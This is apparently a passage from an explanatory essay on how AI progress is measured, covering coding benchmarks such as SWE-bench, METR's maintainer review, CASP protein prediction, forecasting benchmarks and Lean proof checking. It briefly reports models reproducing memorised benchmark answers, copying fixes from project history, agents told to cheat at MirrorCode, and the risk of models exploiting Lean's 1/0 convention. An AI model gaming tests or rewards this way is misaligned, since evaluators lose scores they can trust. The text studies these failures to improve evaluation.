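SWE-bench seemed to meet all three criteria for a good measure of progress. A computer can check a fix without human help. The reports came from real users, and the projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, while earlier coding benchmarks mostly asked for a few self-contained lines. Finding a fault in that much code takes skills that a programmer's assistant also needs, so success seemed likely to transfer to everyday programming. Researchers could keep adding new issues to limit contamination. The tasks were also hard, and in 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

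### What the cleaned-up version tests

Some of the original tasks were unfair because the issue report was vague or the tests were too specific. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. It called the result SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies soon quoted scores on it when they released models.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that most of these 500 tasks were small. The reviewers had estimated that an experienced engineer could fix 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. Nearly half of the tasks came from Django, and half of the issues dated from 2020 or earlier.

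The steps that made the tasks checkable also made them less representative. Requiring a fix to come with tests favours small, isolated bugs. The reviewers then removed unclear reports, although programmers often have to work from unclear requests. Brand and Denain concluded that a high score would be strong evidence that AI could fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects, but not that it could do software engineering in general.

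Scores also depend on the software that lets a model search and edit files. With custom software, Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2%.

### Asking the maintainers

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, published a study that compared the automated tests with maintainers' decisions. It recruited four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintains Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one maintains pytest, a testing tool.

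The 296 fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to look for good fixes that the tests had wrongly rejected.

The maintainers reviewed the fixes on GitHub as they normally would, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They accepted each fix or requested changes, gave a reason, and estimated how close the fix was to being acceptable.

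Such decisions are partly subjective, so METR needed to know how often the maintainers would turn down good work. It mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although they judged the average human fix to be about 90% of the way to being acceptable. METR then treated 68% as full marks:

adjusted score = share of tasks with an accepted fix ÷ 0.68

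If the maintainers accept a model's fixes for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 0.34 ÷ 0.68, or 50%. Fixes that fail the automated tests count as rejected.

The five models passed the tests in 56% of their attempts on average. Their maintainer scores, adjusted for the maintainers' strictness with human work, were about 24 percentage points lower, at roughly 32%. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down nearly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

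The adjustment is uncertain because the maintainers' acceptance rate for human fixes is based on 47 fixes, which gives it a standard error of about 7 points. If the true rate were 61%, the model in the example would score 56% instead of 50%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But even if the true rate were 54%, two standard errors below the estimate, the average gap between tests and maintainers would still be about 17 points.

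### Why the maintainers said no

Maintainers rejected fixes for three main reasons. Some fixes did not solve the reported problem or had bugs. Some solved it but broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions.

Fixes in the first two groups are clearly false passes, since they passed the tests but didn't work. The badly written fixes in the third group are false passes only if the score is meant to show whether a project could use the AI's work, rather than whether AI can repair the fault. Poor style matters in practice because someone has to understand the code the next time it needs changing.

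The reasons maintainers rejected fixes changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more fixes that passed without solving the problem. Maintainers accepted only slightly more fixes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's failures were only in style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality, which a test score alone would not show.

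METR also checked whether the maintainers were rejecting fixes only over minor details. It counted a fix as successful if they considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, and the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

The evidence that tests exaggerate the speed of progress is much weaker. The models' adjusted maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, maintainer scores rose faster than test scores.

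METR's main caution is that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise and resubmit a fix after a maintainer comments on it. The 47 human fixes had already been through that process. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable fixes, and it expects that better instructions could solve many of the style problems.

Unlike in ordinary work, the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks. They may also have recognised some old human fixes. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. The study covered only three projects, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well behind the best models.

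### When tests reject a good fix

While METR mostly looked for bad fixes that passed, OpenAI looked for good ones that failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

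- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, because they required details of the human fix that a correct solution did not need.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, because they checked for features that the report had not mentioned.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a test can be too narrow. The task was to add extra information about the code to a diagram. The programmer who made the change named a function "get_annotation", and the tests require that name. A model that names its function something else fails, even if its diagram is correct.

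In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests were too broad. The original pull request fixed three faults in one function, but the report given to the model described only one of them. Models often fixed that fault but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI audited. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks outside that group. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5–10% of all tasks were faulty, after examining 40 that five leading systems had all failed to solve.

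METR's result looks harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed fixes for 27 issues, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one of those issues. But METR did not select tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed, where unfair tests are most likely. With only 27 issues, the true share of affected issues could also plausibly be almost 20%.

False fails limit the highest possible score. If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks without knowing the tests, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so it had little room left to rise, and progress would have seemed to stall even if models had kept improving.

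### Remembering the answer

Models could exceed the ceiling by using information remembered from training. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the issue report does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. That detail, apparently learned from Django's release notes, revealed what the tests would require.

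GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On a 500-task benchmark, those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score improved over the previous six months.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their human fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one fix word for word. Given only the ID of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash described the problem and reproduced the exact change.

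Training-data contamination makes unfair tests more damaging. A skilled model that was not trained on a project's later code may fail a narrow test that a weaker model passes because it memorized that code. The benchmark then partly ranks models by how much of the answer was in their training data. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

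### The same faults in SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks from a wider range of projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one, running the tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task separately and found 249 broken tasks.

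The second audit looked for errors in both directions:

| Fault | Effect on an honest model's score |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the instructions don't mention | Too low, because correct work fails |
| Instructions leave out something the tests require | Too low, because the model can't know what to build |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Too low, because following them leads to failure |
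| Tests check too little | Too high, because unfinished work passes |

The engineers most often chose the last fault for 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose it for 4.1%. By either count, the three faults that lower scores affected roughly 23–25% of the benchmark. If those tasks were impossible, a model could score at most about 77% without cheating. The best score was 80.3%, so models must have passed some of the faulty tasks, by guessing the missing details or by other means.

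The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% therefore reflects both real improvement and other effects, and the scores alone can't be used to separate them.

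*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, in which 15–24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. This figure differs from OpenAI's partly because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

OpenAI traces the problem to the source of the tasks. Contributors and maintainers discuss a change at length, and they write tests to check that change, not every possible solution. A task taken from a real project can therefore be realistic but have tests that grade solutions poorly.

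In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audits, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of tasks. Readers could then see whether a model's lead depends on faulty tasks.

### Timing developers with and without AI

Measuring how much time coding AI saves is a more direct test of whether it is useful. Earlier experiments found large savings, but often on artificial tasks. In one, programmers with AI finished a basic web server 56% faster than those without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that instead used work developers already wanted to do.

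Sixteen developers took part. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They listed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

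The developers fixed the list of tasks before the coin flip. This prevented a problem that affects studies of how much code people write, in which AI can raise the count by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. Other developers usually reviewed the finished work, and the recorded time included any changes they asked for. The measure was:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

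The developers had expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%. Instead, AI increased task time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

At that time, the best models could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR suggests that the maintainers' later rejections make the slowdown a little less surprising. A developer still has to check and rewrite a fix that passes the tests but is not good enough to merge.

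The trial does not show that AI slowed programmers in general. These developers knew their projects unusually well, so AI had less to add, and the projects had very high standards. Becker and colleagues found evidence that several such features contributed to the slowdown, and warned that later models might produce a different result.

A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that time changed by −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 new developers. Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

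By then, AI had become so popular that it was hard to make a fair comparison. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

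The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR considers its estimates probably a lower bound on the time saved and very weak evidence of the true amount. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall, and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected it to help substantially. This suggests that the missing tasks affected the estimates, but the reanalysis could not recover them.

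Measuring time had also become difficult. Developers would start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they waited, so it was unclear how many hours they had spent on each.

Using company records avoids the problem of finding volunteers but brings back the problem of measuring output by counting code. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Based on this report, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which the first trial was designed to avoid assuming. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

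### Letting maintainers write the criteria

Newer benchmarks are designed to include some of the maintainers' judgement in an automatic grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They set the requirements a solution must meet before they would merge it, and any solution that fails one of them scores zero.

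In one task, the model had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of multi-line warnings through it and printed the rest directly. The program's output was the same, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the new place and the rest would still go to the old one.

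FrontierCode also addresses the problem in the pylint task by having an AI model adapt the tests when a solution uses a different function name from the original. The grader checks tests written by the agent by running them on the old, faulty code, where they should fail. Another AI model reviews the style.

These methods catch more kinds of bad work and accept more kinds of good work, but they depend on AI graders, which make mistakes. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports a false-pass rate 81% below SWE-Bench Pro's. It keeps the tasks private, so outsiders cannot easily check that figure.

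Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter rules. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The new version separates models more clearly than version 1.1 did. Opus 5.5 led the open-weight model Kimi K3 by about 10 points on the old version and 28 on the new one.

The new version is designed to test requirements that the instructions leave out. For example, if a report describes a bug in one part of a program and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. OpenAI had counted unstated requirements as a flaw in SWE-Bench Pro. Whether an unstated requirement is fair to test depends on whether a competent programmer could work it out from the existing code, and reasonable reviewers may disagree about that.

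Maintainers' past decisions are also an imperfect standard. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found subtle errors in it. One merged change contained a security hole.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) addresses contamination by using private code licensed from companies. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so one faulty task could change a model's score by up to 10 percentage points, however many times the model attempted it.

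### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR released in June 2026, avoids most arguments about what a correct solution should do. An agent gets a working program that it can run but whose code it cannot read, along with the program's documentation and some example tests. It then has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 25 programs include compression tools, biology software, and interpreters, which run code written in a programming language.

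The grader runs both programs on hundreds or thousands of inputs and compares what they print, which must match exactly in every test. About a third of the tests are hidden, so an agent cannot succeed by storing the expected answers in a table. The agent has no internet access, and the grader removes the original program before testing the new one, so the new one cannot pass its inputs on to it. According to Epoch AI, agents that were told to cheat failed to do so.

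This design largely removes the false fails that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. If an agent isn't sure what the program should do, it can run the original and see. It doesn't have to guess function names, because the tests check only the output.

The tasks can also be much larger. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology tool with about 16,000 lines of code. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, but it did not measure how long experts take. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a rarely used command. They do not count as solutions under the strict rule, although most people would consider the work finished.

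In the first results, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs (The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*). The benchmark's developers said the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% (quoted in Import AI, 2026).

MirrorCode gives up some realism in return. Programmers rarely have a finished program that shows exactly what they should build. They have to find out what people need, choose between designs and change their plans. Epoch AI itself calls the setting "highly structured". The grader also does not assess code quality, so an agent could pass with a program that no maintainer would want to look after. Because the program already exists, success does not show that an agent can come up with a new one that people want to use.

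Contamination also remains possible, because the original programs are open source and models have probably seen their code during training. Epoch AI tested for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they did not seem to remember and failed on some that they did. Models also did almost as well when required to use rarely used programming languages. Both findings suggest that memorisation was not the main reason for their success, but Epoch AI cannot rule out that it helped.

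Because easily checked tasks are also easy to train on, MirrorCode scores may rise faster than AI's ability to do software work that has no finished program to copy. Meta released ProgramBench, a benchmark with much the same design, in May 2026. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* points out that ProgramBench's many automatic checks can reward a model for partial progress during training. By October, *ProgramGym* (2026) had described how to produce training environments for rebuilding programs in large numbers.

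## Protein structures and forecasts: answers supplied by the world

Coding benchmarks based on public projects are prone to contamination because the answers are already online. Researchers can avoid this by asking about facts that are still unpublished or unknown, such as the shape of a protein that a laboratory is about to measure or the result of an election a month away. AI systems answer first, so they cannot have memorised the result. Researchers then score the answers against the measured shape or the election result instead of an examiner's key.

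The drawback is that a forecast about next year can't be checked for a year, whereas a program can test a software fix in minutes. Each question can also be used only once, because newer models may learn the answer after it becomes public.

### How CASP keeps the answers secret

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily find the order of the amino acids (the sequence), but measuring the shape can take months or years. Since 1994, research groups have competed every two years to predict shapes from sequences in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure:

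1. Laboratories that have determined a structure, or soon will, give the organisers its sequence before publishing the structure.
2. The organisers release suitable sequences. According to CASP (2026), they did this from May to August in the latest round.
3. Research groups submit predicted structures.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

The contest depends on laboratories' goodwill. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 laboratory groups in 15 countries offered 103 structures for the 2024 round, CASP16. In its instructions for 2026, CASP forbids laboratories to publish their data before the predictions are in, and in return invites them to co-author papers.

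The instructions also discourage laboratories from offering proteins that AlphaFold3, a leading prediction program, already handles well. This helps prevent saturation, but it makes progress harder to track, because the same average score may take more skill in a later round.

### How GDT scores a prediction

The usual score for a single protein chain is GDT_TS, a version of the global distance test. Software lays the predicted structure over the measured one and calculates the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. The score is the average of those four percentages. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and bonded atoms in a protein are mostly 1 to 2 ångströms apart.

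Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids, and a prediction places 60 of them within 1 ångström, 80 within 2, 92 within 4 and 96 within 8:

GDT_TS = (60 + 80 + 92 + 96) ÷ 4 = 82

The other four amino acids lower the score by the same amount whether they are 9 ångströms out of place or 30. A prediction that placed 96 amino acids perfectly would score at least 96, even if the four misplaced ones formed the pocket where a drug binds. GDT_TS therefore measures the overall shape well but can hide an error in the part that matters most to a chemist.

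### AlphaFold's result in 2020

AlphaFold2, from the company that built AlphaGo, entered CASP in 2020. It compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. A neural network trained on published structures uses such clues to predict the position of each atom and estimate how accurate the prediction is.

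In that round, the best predictions for each target had a median GDT_TS above 90. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) credits AlphaFold2 with largely solving structure prediction for single proteins. Its predictions were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

Scores for single proteins have since levelled off, probably because of limits in the measurements. Laboratory structures contain small errors, so even a perfect prediction would not match them exactly. A grader based on real measurements can therefore be wrong, and in CASP16, comparisons with predictions led an assessor to suggest possible corrections to three of the measured structures.

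### What remains difficult

CASP16 included 101 targets, and 110 research groups took part. Its results were much weaker outside single proteins:

| Prediction | Result in CASP16 |
|---|---|
| Several proteins joined in a complex | Leading groups predicted slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy |
| Antibodies attached to their targets | The most successful group did poorly on three of eight |
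| RNA | Almost always poor unless a related structure was known |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | An accurate structure of a previously unknown shape for one of ten targets |

The figure for complexes comes from *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, and the others from Kryshtafovych and colleagues. Antibodies are probably hard to predict because an antibody and its target do not evolve together in a way that shows where they touch. RNA is most likely hard because there are too few known structures to train on. This fits Wei's argument that AI improves fastest where it can learn from many checked answers.

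CASP16 was also more realistic than earlier rounds, in which the organisers told participants how many copies of each protein a complex contained. Researchers often do not know this number. In CASP16 the organisers withheld it at first, and many groups still worked it out for about 70% of the targets.

The next round, CASP17, ended with a conference in Rome in late November 2026. Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several first places, including those for single proteins and for complexes overall. The team's software runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their results. Xinhua gives only rankings, which don't show how far accuracy has improved since 2024.

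### From a high score to laboratory use

Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) credits AlphaFold with speeding up molecular research. But whether a prediction is good enough depends on what researchers want to use it for.

CASP16 used data from two drug companies, Roche and Idorsia, to test predictions of how small molecules would fit into proteins the companies were studying. AlphaFold3 had a median error of just over 1 ångström. Computational researchers usually count anything below 2.5 ångströms as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist choosing which compound to make next would need an error of about 1 ångström or less. Only around half of the predictions met that standard.

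Even this probably overstates how well AlphaFold3 would do on a new drug project. Of the 228 complexes in the data, 189 involved the same protein, and public databases already contained structures similar to parts of many of the molecules. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite another study in which such methods were much less accurate on new kinds of complex.

Drug developers also need to know how strongly a molecule binds. Participants ranked molecules by binding strength, and the correlation between predicted and measured rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.42, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Ignoring ties, they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Their rankings did not improve after the organisers gave them the measured structures, so an accurate structure was not enough to predict binding strength.

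A high score can also mislead when a protein has more than one working shape. A prediction may match one shape almost perfectly but not show another that a drug needs to fit.

Laboratories also need to know which predictions to trust, and AlphaFold2 is good at identifying them. CASP16's organisers supplied about 8,000 predicted structures per protein. The structure with the highest AlphaFold2 confidence typically scored only about 0.02 below the best one, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. General coding agents are much worse at judging their own work. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that they could predict structures reasonably well with access to databases, but were barely better than chance at choosing between their attempts.

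### Scoring a probability

Forecasting benchmarks ask about public events, such as whether a company will go public by a certain date. A forecaster gives a probability, and the Brier score measures how far it was from the outcome:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

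Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25.

A single question is weak evidence of which forecaster is better, though, because the exaggerated forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The honest forecaster's average lead would reach two standard errors only after about 84 independent questions like this one. Leading forecasters are usually much closer together, so comparing them takes far more questions.

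### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) uses only questions that are unresolved when the forecasts are submitted. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), superforecasters are a better expert baseline than subject specialists, who often forecast poorly even in their own field.

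Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the other half from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and Wikipedia entries. This produces many questions with little effort, but not all of them matter. *AIA Forecaster* criticises the use of questions about chess players' Elo ratings.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

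AI caught up slightly sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these questions a better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events.

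The superforecasters, however, made their forecasts in 2024. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that the newest models answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with "a frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

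### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same new questions. It compares the combined forecast of ten professionals with that of ten bots, picked by their results on other questions. A reader objected that the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 comparison set single models against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. Metaculus's method also answers this objection, because it compares two groups.

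For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus scores the bots by the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. The last column below shows what each average score would mean on a question where the professionals gave the true outcome a 50% chance.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
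|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports what is effectively a tie for the summer. The best individuals were still human. Professionals took the top four places but only six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament, in August.

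### Leaks from the future

Researchers who do not want to wait for outcomes can test AI on past events, but it is hard to hide what happened next. A model's training data may include the outcome, and a search limited to pages from before March may return an article updated in April. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming that AI beats superforecasters rely on past events, and that many acknowledge such leaks. It does not accept these papers as conclusive.

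Live tests prevent these leaks, but researchers cannot repeat them under the same conditions, because the information available online keeps changing.

### Copying the market price

A model can also do well by copying other people's forecasts. In a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens might trade at 36 cents, which implies a probability of about 36%. For each market question, ForecastBench gives participants the market's estimate from ten days before forecasts are due.

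Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well someone would do by submitting that estimate unchanged. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. These were the results for market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
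| Someone who copied the market estimate | 70.9 |
| The institute's own test models, with the estimate | 68.1 |
| The institute's own test models, without it | 51.5 |

The institute's test models did little better without the market estimate than someone who always answered 50%. When given the estimate, they did worse than if they had just copied it. About three-quarters of all leaderboard entries scored no higher than a forecaster that copies the estimate. A score of 70 may therefore reflect no forecasting skill.

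Cassi and the superforecasters both saw the market estimates, so access to them does not make the comparison unfair. But it does make a forecaster's lead over one that just copies the estimates more informative than its total score. Dominus also cautions that a forecast close to the market price may not have been copied. Metaculus guards against copying by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

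### Too few independent questions

By August 2026, only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered had been resolved. Their index on these questions had fallen from 80.3 in April to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traces the drop to the difficulty adjustment, which depends on the whole pool of questions. Anyone who compared index values from different months would have wrongly concluded that the superforecasters had become less skilled.

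Related questions make the sample smaller still. A war could change the answers to questions about oil prices, inflation and shipping all at once. If the scores on n questions have the same average correlation r with each other, they provide about as much information as this many independent questions:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 50 questions have a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, they provide about as much information as 8 independent questions (50 ÷ 5.9). Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for this reason. Even so, *FutureEval Spring Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a bots' score of −1.25 with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, based on 99 questions. Halving the width of that interval would take about 400 questions.

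### Comparing proteins and public events

| | CASP | Live forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | About three to seven months | Days to months, depending on the question |
| Noise | Low, since each structure has many positions to compare | High, since many questions have a single yes-or-no outcome |
| Expert baseline | The accuracy of laboratory measurement | Superforecasters or professionals |
| Use of the answer | Can last for years | Ends when the event happens |

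CASP needs far fewer questions than forecasting to show that one method is better than another. It also has a fixed standard of comparison, laboratory accuracy, which does not depend on who takes part. Forecasting has no such standard, because if some events are truly unpredictable, even a perfect forecaster would have a Brier score above 0, and nobody knows how far above.

Protein predictions are also more useful in themselves. The AI tool ESMFold2 has produced a large public atlas of predicted structures (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*), and biologists can use it without waiting for a contest. Many ForecastBench questions, by contrast, are useful only as tests. Forecasting skill may be more valuable than the answers to those questions, since a team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks (Alexander, 2026,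 *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

It is less clear whether that skill carries over to the questions decision-makers ask. A government may want to know how a policy would change the crime rate, not just what the rate will be. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such "if" questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. "If" questions are also hard to grade, because graders can observe results only under the policy that was adopted.

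The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This lets them check answers to questions about cause and effect, but in a simulation rather than the real world.

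## Mathematics: contests, open problems and computer-checked proofs

Experts can check a mathematical proof from the text alone, without waiting for events as they would with a forecast. But they may need months to read a long proof, so researchers who want to measure AI's progress in mathematics need quicker ways to grade proofs.

### Three ways to grade mathematics

The easiest way to grade a mathematics test is to compare each final answer with a key. This doesn't check the reasoning, so someone who simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes would get full marks. It also limits the test to questions with short answers, whereas most research in mathematics produces proofs.

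Human judges can follow an argument in ordinary language, give partial credit and say whether a result is interesting. But they are slow, and they sometimes overlook a gap in a long proof.

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules and axioms. Mathematicians have built a shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean, called Mathlib. A proof checker can handle long proofs, but it can't grade even a correct proof unless it is written in the checker's language.

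A proof checker also can't detect that a statement means something different from what its author intended. Suppose somebody asks an AI system to prove that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0. In ordinary mathematics no such number exists, and 1/0 has no value. But *The Twenty Lines*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, explains that a function in Lean has a value at every point, and that Lean defines 1/0 as 0. The system can therefore choose x = 0, and Lean will accept a one-line proof. A model rewarded for accepted proofs could learn to exploit such differences.

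Problems stated in ordinary language can be unclear too. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many open questions, and Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of the ambiguous ones. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the list changed from "open" to "solved", but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. An AI system that appears to solve a problem listed as open may therefore only have found an old paper.

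### The International Mathematical Olympiad

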